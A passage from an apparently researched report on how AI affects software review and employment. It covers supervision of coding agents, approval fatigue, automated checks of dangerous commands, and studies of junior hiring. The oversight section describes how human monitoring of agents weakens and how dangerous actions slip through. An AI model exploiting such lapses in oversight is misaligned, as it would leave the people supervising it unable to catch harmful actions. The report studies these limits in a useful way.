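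The small rise in releases could mean that people were still holding back code that was not ready. But Demirer and colleagues inferred the human bottleneck from how the gains shrink at each stage, without observing the reviewers. A similar pattern would appear if developers put more changes into each release or used AI to write code they never intended to publish. The study also covers only public projects, which leaves out most of the software that companies write for themselves.

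Getting more software past the reviewers might not have been worth much anyway. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps rose in three of the four online marketplaces they examined and changed little in the fourth. Total use of new apps in the three months after launch did not rise in any of the four.

### Public projects that review more

Human review of AI-written code seems to have increased in public projects. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined pull requests that AI agents had written and developers had merged. In mid-2025, more than half had no human review. By early 2026, about 14% had none, the same share as for pull requests that people had written.

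Many maintainers of public projects do not work to an employer's target, so the contrast with the software company fits the idea that pressure reduces checking more than AI itself does. This is weak evidence, though, because the projects differ from the company in many other ways.

The result also depends on what counts as a review. For 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked for it, compared with 21.5% of those by people. AI-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. The paper also cites work by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time.

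### Letting an agent act without approval

Users can supervise a coding agent while it works, as well as review its code afterwards. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for permission before each action unless the user had switched on automatic approval. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used the agent for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

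Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise as they gain experience, from checking each step in advance to letting the agent run and stepping in when it goes wrong. This is plausible, but stepping in later gives less protection, because the agent may already have deleted a file. Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. In 32% of them the user was supplying missing technical details or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the beginning, in which case the figures overstate how much individual users change.

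Among requests from other companies' software, people were involved in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of steps. Only 0.8% of all actions appeared irreversible, but Anthropic used Claude to make these classifications and could not see what checks its customers carried out later.

Permission requests may not have been protecting users much. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of them. A high approval rate is expected because most requests are harmless. But as in the contracting paradox, a reviewer who rarely finds a problem has little reason to look for one. To test whether people would notice a bad request, the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm and replaced one request in each session with a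 clearly dangerous command.

| | Dangerous commands stopped |
|---|---|
| Testers, all sessions | 13.6% |
| Testers, early in a session | about 17% |
| Testers, after 50 or more requests | about 5% |
| Automated check | 89% |

The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. They also worked in a test environment where a mistake would have no consequences for them, and a programmer who could lose a real customer database might be more careful. The decline over a session is probably the more useful result, because it suggests that each additional request makes people less attentive to the next one.

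In August 2026 Anthropic replaced step-by-step approval with the automated check as the default for individual subscribers and small teams. The company has a commercial interest in the change, since it reports that business customers who use the check complete about 25% more pull requests. Willison agreed that constant approval requests do not lead to safe behaviour, but pointed out that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

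The testers approved actions so casually that keeping their review as a second check would have added little protection. They stopped only six commands that the automated check had allowed, so using both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Users seem to pay more attention when they make fewer, larger decisions. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed before starting work, compared with 3% of its requests to take single actions. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a mode that lets the user edit and approve the whole plan at the start, because people sometimes stop paying attention to repeated requests. Many of the rejected plans were probably unwanted rather than dangerous, and an agent may still carry out a good plan unsafely. Even so, reading one plan carefully may well prevent more mistakes than approving a hundred requests with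 little attention.

### Less effort when the AI is confident

Workplace records rarely show how hard a reviewer tried, but experiments can measure effort. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked people online to judge whether statements were true or false. Participants saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true and a link to a web search on the subject. The researchers measured effort by how long people took, whether they clicked the link, and whether they said they had used an outside source. People made less effort when the AI's confidence was high.

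It is partly sensible for participants to try less hard when the AI is confident and usually right, because there are fewer mistakes to catch. Their own information also became only slightly less accurate when they tried less hard.

Their larger mistake was to trust themselves too much. When the AI was confident, people who saw its estimate overruled it so often that they did worse than if they had always agreed with it. The best arrangement in the experiment was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and give people the uncertain ones. This supports the view that a firm can drop some human review without losing accuracy, provided it drops only the review of cases where the AI is confident.

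A firm can do this safely only if it knows that the AI's confidence is justified. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky could check because they used statements that other people had already established as true or false. A software company has no such list of correct answers for new code. The participants had no quota to meet, so the experiment shows that people relax even without pressure for output, but not how much more they would relax under it.

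In the August 2026 version of the paper, the researchers estimated what would happen if a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, replaced the GPT-4o used in the experiment. The best arrangement would give people far fewer statements than before, though still a substantial share, and would be barely more accurate than the AI alone. This calculation treats all wrong answers as equally bad. In a company where one wrong command could delete the customer database, it would make sense to keep people checking such commands even when the AI is almost certain, and to have them spend less time on mistakes that are easy to fix.

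## Studies of firms before and after they adopted AI

Programming tools also provide some of the best evidence on whether firms employ fewer people once they have AI. Economists compare firms' hiring and staff numbers before and after adoption. A fair comparison is hard to make because firms choose when to adopt, and early adopters differ from other firms in ways that affect hiring regardless of AI.

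### How early adopters differ

Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied 5,414 companies that already used GitHub to store their code. Between January 2023 and June 2025, 62% of them bought GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code as a programmer types and answers questions about it. The buyers already looked different before the company version of Copilot went on sale:

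| Before Copilot | Later adopters | Non-adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of employees | 10,754 | 4,218 |
| Technical staff | 14.2% | 10.1% |
| Junior staff | 57.7% | 62.8% |
| New hires each month, as a share of staff | 2.80% | 2.15% |
| Growth in staff, year to September 2022 | 10.5% | 5.4% |

If both groups had kept growing at these rates, a simple comparison a year later would have made it look as if Copilot had increased jobs by about 5%, even if it had no effect.

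Hiring of technical staff boomed in 2021 and began to fall in March 2022, ten months before companies could buy Copilot. Firms that later adopted Copilot had a bigger boom and then a bigger slowdown than firms that never did. Compared with the non-adopters, their technical hiring fell by about 10% after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but their technical workforce was about 7% larger than before. The earlier boom may explain both figures, so neither is clear evidence that AI destroys or creates jobs.

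### Contract dates fixed in advance

Raymond and Dillon needed something that led some firms to adopt AI earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans. They found it in the way large companies buy software. Lawyers, security staff and buyers at these companies have to approve a new tool before programmers can install it. They already meet about once a year to review the company's GitHub contract, and approving Copilot at that meeting takes much less effort than arranging a separate one.

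GitHub and its customers had scheduled these reviews before Copilot went on sale in January 2023. A firm due for review that February had an easy opportunity to buy it ten months before a firm due in December. Firms with early and late reviews had similar hiring rates, industries and mixes of staff. They differed in size because GitHub's sales teams had originally signed up the largest customers early in the year. However, allowing for separate trends by size and industry barely changed the results.

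Twelve months after their review, firms were about 19 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for a review, and they hired 7.6% fewer technical staff per month.

### From 7.6% to 29%

The 7.6% is an average over all the reviewed firms, but the review did not change whether most of them adopted Copilot. Some would have bought it by then anyway, and others did not buy it. If reviews affect hiring only by leading firms to adopt Copilot, the whole difference must come from the 19 firms in every 100 that adopted it because of the review, and hiring at those firms must have fallen by far more than 7.6%.

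To estimate by how much, Raymond and Dillon divide the change in hiring by the change in adoption. They use natural logarithms for the division and then convert the answer back into a percentage. Their headline figure of 29% comes from hires counted by quarter, whereas the 7.6% comes from hires counted by month, so the two belong to parallel calculations:

| | Monthly hires | Quarterly hires |
|---|---|---|
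| Change in hiring at reviewed firms | −7.6% | −7.0% |
| The same change as a logarithm | −0.079 | −0.073 |
| Extra share of firms that had adopted | 0.193 | 0.215 |
| Logarithm divided by extra share | −0.41 | −0.34 |
| **Change in hiring at firms that adopted because of the review** | **−34%** | **−29%** |

A firm that used to hire 55 technical workers a quarter would now hire about 39.

The 29% estimate is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 61% to a rise of 9%, so the quarterly data alone are consistent with Copilot having no effect. The monthly estimate of 7.6% is statistically distinguishable from zero, but not by much. Dividing by such a small share of firms also magnifies any error about five times. For example, if something else about contract reviews had lowered hiring by 2%, the monthly estimate for adopters would shrink from 34% to about 26%.

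Raymond and Dillon therefore tested whether the reviews themselves reduce hiring, perhaps because they coincide with budget cuts. They found no effect from reviews before Copilot existed, but they could follow hiring for only two quarters after those reviews. After the 2023 reviews, hiring fell mainly in the third and fourth quarters, so the test would have missed an equally slow effect of budget cuts. The finding that reviewed firms hired no fewer accountants is more persuasive, because a general hiring freeze would probably have affected accountants too.

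### Fewer hires without more departures

The reviewed firms did not lose noticeably more technical staff through layoffs or resignations. The estimates rule out an increase in departures of more than about 12%. The firms also seem to have advertised fewer technical jobs, but each advertisement stayed open for about as long as before. This suggests they wanted fewer people rather than had trouble finding them.

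The total number of technical staff did not change detectably either, but a fall in hiring takes a long time to show up in the total. The average firm had 823 technical workers and hired about 18 a month. Hiring 7.6% fewer would leave it with 16 fewer people after a year, or 2% of its technical staff, which is too small for the study to detect. The estimate was a fall of 1.6%. If Copilot caused all of it, the firms that adopted because of the review would have ended up with about 8% fewer technical staff, although the margin of error is larger than the estimate. Reduced hiring would not appear in a count of layoffs that employers attribute to AI.

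### Junior and experienced software engineers

Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40% at firms that adopted AI because of the review. This estimate is uncertain too, with a confidence interval from a fall of 72% to a rise of 1%. Hiring of experienced software engineers showed no clear change.

Comparisons between jobs give firmer results. Raymond and Dillon used an AI model to estimate from old job descriptions how much of each job consisted of writing, testing, explaining or correcting code. The share ranged from 47% for software engineers to 5% for design engineers. At reviewed firms, junior hiring in the four jobs with the most coding fell by about 16% relative to the other four, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. Hiring of experienced workers showed no such pattern. This strengthens the case that Copilot was responsible, because a general cut in junior recruitment would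 have affected all eight jobs.

Reviewed firms hired about 13% fewer experienced software engineers from outside, while the number of posts they filled from within did not clearly change. The experienced engineers they did hire were better qualified. The share with a graduate degree rose by 4.7 percentage points, and the average time since their first degree rose by 1.3 years.

The direction of this shift is more credible than its size. Like the 7.6%, the 1.3-year increase is an average over all reviewed firms. If Copilot caused the whole increase, the firms that adopted it because of the review must have hired engineers with nearly seven more years of experience than the usual average of about nine. The data come from online professional profiles, about half of which lack the date of the degree.

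Copilot might also have led firms to hire more engineers in India, where pay is lower, by helping engineers there understand unfamiliar code from a distance. Raymond and Dillon found no sign of this, but their estimates for India are too imprecise to rule it out.

### How far the Copilot results reach

The companies in the study had more than 8,000 employees on average, and all were headquartered in the Americas or Europe. A small software firm might instead respond to cheaper programming by taking on more projects and hiring more programmers. The data also end in June 2025, when Copilot mostly completed code and answered questions. Agents that finish whole programming tasks could replace experienced staff, or could increase demand for them by giving firms much more software to manage. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, although the company is unlikely to want to advertise a fall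 in junior hiring.

The study cannot show what happened to the people these firms did not hire. They may have found programming jobs at smaller companies or taken other technical work. Adopters may also have won business from rivals, which would then have needed fewer staff. In that case, more jobs would have been lost across the market than at the adopters alone.

Copilot accounts for only part of the wider slump in technical hiring. Technical hiring at the companies in the sample fell by 29% between 2022 and 2024, which matches the estimated effect of Copilot only by coincidence. Raymond and Dillon attribute between 10% and 51% of that fall to Copilot, depending on how many firms they assume responded as strongly as those that adopted it because of a review. Firms that never bought Copilot also slowed their hiring, from 2.7% of their technical workforce each month to 1.8%.

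### Danish workplaces that encourage chatbots

A Danish study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), found no such fall in hiring. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of jobs, hours and pay. The workers came from 11 occupations that AI chatbots could affect strongly, including accounting, teaching and software development. About 43% had an employer that encouraged them to use chatbots.

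Workers who used chatbots at such workplaces earned about 9% more than similar workers who neither used chatbots nor worked at such a workplace. But the records show they already earned more before chatbots existed, so this is another case where adopters differed from the start. After accounting for that difference, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on pay or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 2% in either direction.

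Early-career employment in several of these occupations has fallen in both Denmark and the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) estimates that US employment of young workers in exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. In the Danish records, the fall was no larger at workplaces that adopted AI than elsewhere. Encouraging chatbot use lowered the share of early-career workers by at most a third of a percentage point. Since 43% of workplaces encouraged it, this would account for at most 0.14 points of a total decline of about 0.6.

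These estimates rule out a cut as deep as the one in the Copilot study across all 11 occupations. If a workplace with 100 staff, 8 of them early in their careers, normally hired three early-career workers a year, hiring 40% fewer would lower their share of staff by about 1.1 percentage points within a year. That is more than three times the largest fall consistent with the Danish data. But a cut limited to software developers could be too small to detect in the average across occupations, and the separate estimate for developers is too imprecise to show whether this happened.

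Encouraging people to use a chatbot is also a much weaker change than buying a programming tool for most of the technical staff. Only 18% of workers used chatbots daily when their employers encouraged it but did nothing else, while 41% of workers whose employers did nothing had still used one at work. The study therefore compares workplaces that use AI more with workplaces that use it less. It also would not detect employers who stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to improve, whether or not they had adopted it.

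Chatbots did change what people worked on. Among users at workplaces with some AI policy or training, about 17% had taken on new tasks because of chatbots, compared with 8% at other workplaces. About 35% of the new AI-related tasks involved checking quality, ethics or compliance, such as teachers looking for homework written by AI. Some of the time AI saves may therefore go into overseeing it, which would help explain why hours did not fall.

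### Studies that use job advertisements

Few researchers can see which firms have bought an AI tool, so some infer adoption from job advertisements. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, count a US firm as an adopter if it has advertised for someone to integrate generative AI into its work. They find that junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms from early 2023, mainly because adopters hired fewer juniors. Senior employment at adopters kept rising.

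This agrees with the Copilot study on who was affected and how, and it covers many more kinds of firm. But no contract date or similar event determined when these firms adopted AI. Employers often cut junior hiring first in a downturn, so adopters that had over-expanded in 2021 might have shown the same pattern without AI. Humlum and Vestergaard also doubt that job advertisements are much of a guide to chatbot use, since a firm can introduce chatbots without recruiting a specialist.

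In *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, Federal Reserve economists Liu and Webber (2026) followed about a million US firms from September 2023 to November 2025. They measured adoption by the share of a firm's earlier job advertisements that asked for AI skills, and found no fall in the total number of jobs that adopters advertised. Taken at face value, their estimates mean that AI raised job advertisements by only about 0.1% in 2025.

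Liu and Webber do not claim that AI caused even this small difference. Adopters advertised slightly more jobs one month later but not a year later, which is consistent with growing firms recruiting AI specialists and other staff at the same time. Total hiring can also stay nearly the same when hiring in one occupation changes a lot. Technical staff were 12.6% of employees in the Copilot study, so if firms hired in the same proportion, a 29% fall in technical hiring would reduce total hiring by less than 4%, which a firm could easily offset by recruiting more salespeople.

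Liberty Street Economics' *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026) addresses part of this problem by comparing job advertisements across occupations. It too found little sign of a distinct decline caused by AI. But comparing whole occupations could miss a shift from junior to experienced staff within an occupation, which was the main change in the Copilot study.

Studies that count employees or vacancies can also miss work that firms buy from freelancers. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) looked at what firms paid to online freelance marketplaces and to AI companies. Among the firms that had relied most on freelancers, each $1 fall in freelance spending was accompanied by about $0.03 of extra spending on AI. A firm can stop using freelancers without laying anyone off, so AI may well replace freelancers before it replaces employees. The $0.03 excludes the time employees spend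 instructing the AI and checking its work, which can cost far more than the AI itself, as the GDPval figures show.

### How different results can describe the same firm

*How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) offers a way to reconcile such findings. It splits the change in a firm's demand for labour after it adopts AI into the effect of higher productivity on its need for all staff and the effect of changes in each type of worker's tasks.

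Suppose a firm has 40 junior and 60 senior employees. AI makes it more competitive, which raises its need for all staff by 10%, but AI also takes over a fifth of the work that juniors did. The firm will then want about 35 juniors (40 × 1.1 × 0.8) and 66 seniors. Three researchers could study this firm and report quite different effects:

| What the researcher measures | Effect of AI |
|---|---|
| All staff | +1% |
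| Junior staff | −12% |
| Junior staff relative to senior staff | −20% |

All three would be right. Liu and Webber measured something like the first row, and Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger measured something closer to the other two. This makes it harder to explain the disagreement over early-career jobs in Denmark, because Humlum and Vestergaard looked specifically at young workers. That disagreement is more likely due to the occupations they studied and how little some of the adopters used AI.

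Findings can also depend on whether a study measures hiring or total staff. The Copilot study detected a fall in hiring but not in total staff.

The studies are not equally informative about cause and effect. The Copilot study has the most convincing source of variation, but its estimates are imprecise and cover a narrow group of firms. The Danish study is far more precise and covers more occupations, but its results depend on the assumption that adopters and other workplaces would otherwise have followed the same trend. It is reasonable to conclude that AI programming tools have reduced the hiring of junior programmers at large companies, and that nobody has yet found a comparable effect of ordinary chatbots across office work.

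### Why firms hire fewer of the people AI helps most

In experiments, inexperienced workers often gain the most from AI, though the evidence for complex tasks is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found in *Generative AI at Work* (2025) that customer support agents with an AI assistant solved about 15% more problems per hour on average. New and less skilled agents improved much more, while the best agents gained little. In the Copilot study, however, firms shifted away from novices.

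The two findings are compatible, because a firm with a fixed amount of work needs fewer people when each person gets more done. Suppose ten juniors complete 10 tasks a week each, and AI raises this to 13. The firm then needs only about eight juniors for the same 100 tasks. If AI makes seniors only 5% faster, the firm still needs nearly all of them. Demand therefore falls most for the group whose productivity rises most, unless the firm finds 30% more junior work.

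The firm may also give the juniors' tasks to a senior engineer who has AI. Experiments that compare novices with and without AI do not test this option. Raymond and Dillon suggest that much junior programming consists of separate tasks that are easy to describe and check. If a senior engineer needs 20 minutes to explain such a task to a junior colleague and about as long to explain it to Copilot, the colleague no longer saves the senior much time. Experienced engineers also decide how a system should fit together and answer for the result, which is harder to hand over. Someone must also check the AI's code, which favours people who can recognise mistakes.

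Some firms may have stopped hiring juniors because they expected too much of AI. Hiring depends on what managers think AI will do over the next few years, and Raymond and Dillon cannot separate the effect of these expectations from the effect of gains that firms had already made. Firms that overestimated the tools would have reason to start hiring juniors again.

Novices may also benefit from AI when they change occupation. Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbot users were more likely than other workers to have changed occupation since ChatGPT came out, particularly to IT support and, less clearly, to office work. The earnings of those who switched had grown 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed people. Chatbots may have helped them do work they had not trained for, although people who have just started an unfamiliar job also have more reason to ask a chatbot for help.

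Raymond and Dillon warn that hiring fewer junior staff could eventually create a shortage of senior staff, much like the "Missing Junior Loop" that Catalini and colleagues describe. The engineers these firms did not hire in 2023 and 2024 would only now be gaining the experience to review code written by other people or by AI.

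## Payroll records and official statistics

A fall in junior hiring at firms that use AI need not mean fewer jobs overall, because people whom large companies do not hire may find jobs at smaller ones. Economists look for wider displacement in payroll records and government surveys, which cover far more employers. But these sources rarely record which employers use AI, so economists can measure changes in employment more easily than they can identify the causes.

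### Jobs and unemployment in late 2026

Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The unemployment rate still fell slightly, to 4.0%, because people left the labour force, which shrank by about 178,000 that month and by 1 million over the year. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics had reported that *Payroll employment increased by 885,000 from October 2025 to October 2026* (2026), but it has since cut its figures for September and October by 78,000.

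These totals do not show whether AI is displacing workers. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs in November, and transport and warehousing lost 13,000, mostly in work that chatbots and coding agents cannot do. But the unemployment rate counts only people who have no job and are looking for one, so it leaves out a graduate who cannot find an office job and instead works in a café or returns to university.

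Rainey quotes economists who disagree about why employers are hiring so few people. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics thinks there are few idle people left to hire. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union sees a stagnant market in which firms neither hire nor fire much. This disagreement matters for AI adoption because a shortage of workers gives firms a reason to automate. The pay data fit Long's view better, since hourly wages rose 3% over the year while prices rose 3.7%. Rising wages are therefore probably not pushing the average US employer towards AI at present.

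### What the Canaries study measures

The best-known study to look for displacement in payroll records is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues revised in August 2026. It uses records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million people in the United States. The main sample has between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at firms that used ADP in every month from January 2021 to June 2026. A smaller sample of firms goes back to 2018.

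Brynjolfsson and colleagues matched job titles to occupations, ranked the occupations by the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues, and divided them into five groups. About 30% of records had no job title, so the researchers filled in missing titles from the same worker's other records where possible.

Each group contains a fifth of the occupations, but the number of workers varies between groups. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) uses a similar sample, in which the most exposed group had 38.3% of employees in November 2022 and the least exposed had 6.4%.

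Following the same firms throughout keeps changes in ADP's client base from distorting the results, but it also leaves out jobs at new firms. Large firms, manufacturers and exposed occupations are more common in the sample than in the economy.

### The six findings

All the changes below run from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, unless the table gives other dates.

| Finding | Main evidence |
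|---|---|
| No widespread displacement | Employment rose about 6% overall and 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations |
| Young workers in exposed occupations fell behind | 19% shortfall at ages 22 to 25, no comparable gap for experienced workers |
| The gap is widening | 15% in July 2025, 19% in June 2026 |
| Firms hired fewer young people rather than losing more | Young workers became less likely to leave their employers, including in the most exposed occupations |
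| Losses were greatest where AI automates tasks | Young employment was about 10% lower for each standard deviation of extra automating use |
| Base pay barely adjusted | Little difference by age or exposure |

The fifth finding relies on Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. Complementary use showed no clear link with young people's employment, but employment of workers in their forties was about 2% higher for each standard deviation increase in such use. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people learn from books and courses, more easily than tacit knowledge, which they gain through practice. Young people's employment did grow more slowly in jobs that rely on codified knowledge, but this pattern is not statistically significant after allowing for how many graduates work in each occupation. The explanation is therefore plausible but not established.

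The finding on pay is also limited because base pay excludes bonuses, overtime and company shares. These matter most in well-paid jobs exposed to AI, so firms could have cut total pay without the cut showing in these data.

Young women are more exposed to AI than young men. On the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's monthly dashboard, 65% of women aged 22 to 25 worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations in November 2022, compared with about half of men. Women's employment has grown more slowly than men's in every group, but the difference in growth between the most and least exposed occupations is almost the same for both sexes.

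### How an 11% fall becomes a 19% shortfall

For workers aged 22 to 25, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the two most exposed groups of occupations with the other three. Employment fell by about 11% in the first and rose by about 10% in the second, so the shortfall is

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 0.19

The exposed occupations had about 57% of young workers at the start. For every 100 young workers in November 2022, the numbers work out like this:

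| | November 2022 | June 2026 | June 2026 if all had grown 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed occupations | 57 | 51 | 63 |
| Less exposed occupations | 43 | 47 | 47 |
| **Total** | **100** | **98** | **110** |

The exposed occupations have 12 fewer workers than the 63 they would have had if employment had grown, a shortfall of 19%. Only about six of those 12 jobs existed in 2022, and the other six were never added.

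A large shortfall can therefore arise without any overall loss of jobs, so the 19% figure does not mean that one young worker in five lost a job to AI. Suppose that five of the 57 had become nurses or electricians instead of clerks and programmers. All 100 would still have had jobs, but with 52 in the exposed occupations and 48 in the others, the shortfall would have been 18%. In the actual data, young people did do worse overall, as their total employment fell by about 2% while employment in every older age group grew.

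### Why earlier versions gave 13% and 16%

The first version of the study, with data to July 2025, found a decline of 13%, and a later version, with data to September, found 16%. Both figures come from a regression that compared more and less exposed young workers within the same firm, so they exclude cuts that affected every kind of job at a firm equally, such as a 5% cut after a fall in sales. The 19% figure is a simple comparison of totals, so it includes the effects of any such cuts.

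The July 2025 figure is 15% on the new measure, so two of the six points between 13% and 19% come from the change of method and four come from a widening gap.

The within-firm results have become less certain since Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved how they match job titles to occupations. Under the original rules for choosing firms, the estimated decline in the most exposed fifth of occupations has shrunk by more than half, to about 5%, and is no longer statistically significant. The decline in the next most exposed fifth is about 12% and remains significant. Under looser rules, the declines are about 7% and 11%, both significant. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that this sensitivity raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI has caused.

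### The pandemic hiring boom

Occupations exposed to AI were already on a different path before ChatGPT. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30 points. The end of the pandemic boom can explain the first 13 points of that fall, which had happened by November 2022. It doesn't explain why relative employment kept falling for more than three years afterwards, to 17 points below its 2018–19 level.

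Employment data for people aged 26 to 30 count against the idea that an earlier hiring boom is the main reason later hiring fell below normal. A firm that took on too many 23-year-olds in 2021 would now have plenty of 28-year-olds and might need fewer new recruits. If this were the main cause, employment of people aged 26 to 30 should have risen unusually fast in exposed occupations, but it has grown slightly more slowly there than in the least exposed ones.

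### Education, interest rates and remote work

Occupations that AI can affect differ from others in many ways, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared occupations that were similar in other respects. Their estimates from this comparison use the sample that goes back to 2018 and compare the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed.

| What the comparison allows for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 |
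|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Whether people can do the job from home | −17.3 points |
| How often job advertisements offer remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points |
| Interest rates, advertised remote work and degrees together | −8.0 points |

Education makes by far the biggest difference. The estimate of 9.1 points is only weakly significant, and the last estimate could be due to chance. School closures during the pandemic may have left new graduates less well prepared, which would have hurt them in office jobs regardless of AI. But AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case allowing for education removes part of AI's own effect. The two explanations are hard to separate because graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed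 fifth. The gap also appears among occupations that employ few graduates, so worse education cannot be the whole explanation.

Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Job advertisements in AI-exposed occupations started falling more than others that year, also before the release, according to *Looking for the Ladder*, by the Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet (described in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*). In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reply that the most exposed occupations are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but hardly exposed to AI.

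The unchanged estimate in the table supports that reply less than it appears to, because the sensitivity scores predate 2020, mainly reflect goods-producing industries, and don't distinguish young workers from old. The gap kept widening after interest rates had peaked and begun to fall, which is more persuasive evidence. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede that the within-firm decline became statistically significant only in 2024, and that other causes probably explain at least part of what happened earlier.

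Researchers still disagree about whether remote work explains the fall in junior hiring in jobs exposed to AI. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that remote work, which may make it harder to train beginners, accounted for the fall. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the calculation with ADP data, they found that junior workers' share of new hires fell where AI exposure was high, but that remote work explained none of the fall. Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and identified juniors by their role, while the ADP study identified them by age, so the data or the definition could explain the disagreement. The gap between more and less exposed jobs also exists among jobs that people cannot do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

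### Smaller gaps in national surveys

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared their sample with the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. The figures show the gap in employment growth for young workers between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations from 2022 to 2024. A negative figure means that employment grew less in the most exposed fifth.

| Sector | ADP sample | National survey |
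|---|---|---|
| All sectors | −13.2 points | −1.9 points |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 points | −21.3 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 points | +24.5 points |

The national gap for all sectors is small enough to be due to chance. Part of the discrepancy with the ADP figure comes from a change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. Without weights, the national gap is about 4 points, which is still less than a third of the ADP figure. Young people may also have moved to employers outside the ADP sample, such as small firms.

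The data agree closely in professional, information and financial services, the sectors where AI would be most expected to replace junior office work. The 19% figure may therefore be a reasonable guide to young people's prospects in such firms, but it is probably too high for the country as a whole.

### Government records of hiring

Tax and employment records cover nearly all US employers, so studies that use them avoid relying on an unrepresentative sample. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) uses such records to track the employment of workers aged 22 to 24 by industry and state. In the fifth of industry-state combinations most exposed to AI, employment in this age group fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because hiring dropped. It stayed stable in less exposed industries. The pattern appeared in most sectors, not only technology.

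The hiring rate for young workers had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because firms employed fewer of them. A firm with 100 young employees that hires 50 a year has a hiring rate of 50%. If the number of young employees falls to 88 and the firm hires 44 a year, the rate is still 50%, although six fewer people get jobs.

Tucker's results confirm that young people's employment fell in industries exposed to AI, but the timing is hard to explain by AI alone. Hiring dropped immediately after ChatGPT came out, when few employers could have put it to much use. Managers may have hired less because of what they expected AI to do, or something else may have reduced hiring at the same time. Tucker estimates that interest-rate policy could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline, and finds some evidence that trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic. The records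 also classify workers by industry rather than occupation, so a cleaner at a software company counts as exposed.

### Why total employment has hardly moved

The Budget Lab at Yale has found little relationship between occupations' AI exposure and changes in total employment. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's summary of Yale's 2026 updates, a follow-up that adjusted for other differences between exposed and unexposed occupations found no evidence of a relationship. Yale uses the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to calculate the official unemployment rate.

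This is compatible with a large effect on beginners. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of employees in Stanford's sample, and about 57% of them worked in the more exposed occupations. An 11% fall in employment among that 57% removes less than 0.5% of all jobs over three and a half years, which job growth elsewhere can easily hide.

Unemployment figures by occupation can also miss beginners. A study by Eckhardt and Goldschlag, which Brookings describes, found that unemployment had risen less in exposed occupations than in others. But the survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked does not count towards any occupation. The San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* attributes the decline in young workers' employment mainly to fewer people moving straight into a job from outside the labour force,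 rather than to layoffs.

Older workers may feel some effects without losing their jobs. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, found that job-finding and job-changing rates have fallen more among workers highly exposed to AI than among others. An employee who cannot easily leave has less leverage to object to how an employer uses AI.

### Missing white-collar jobs

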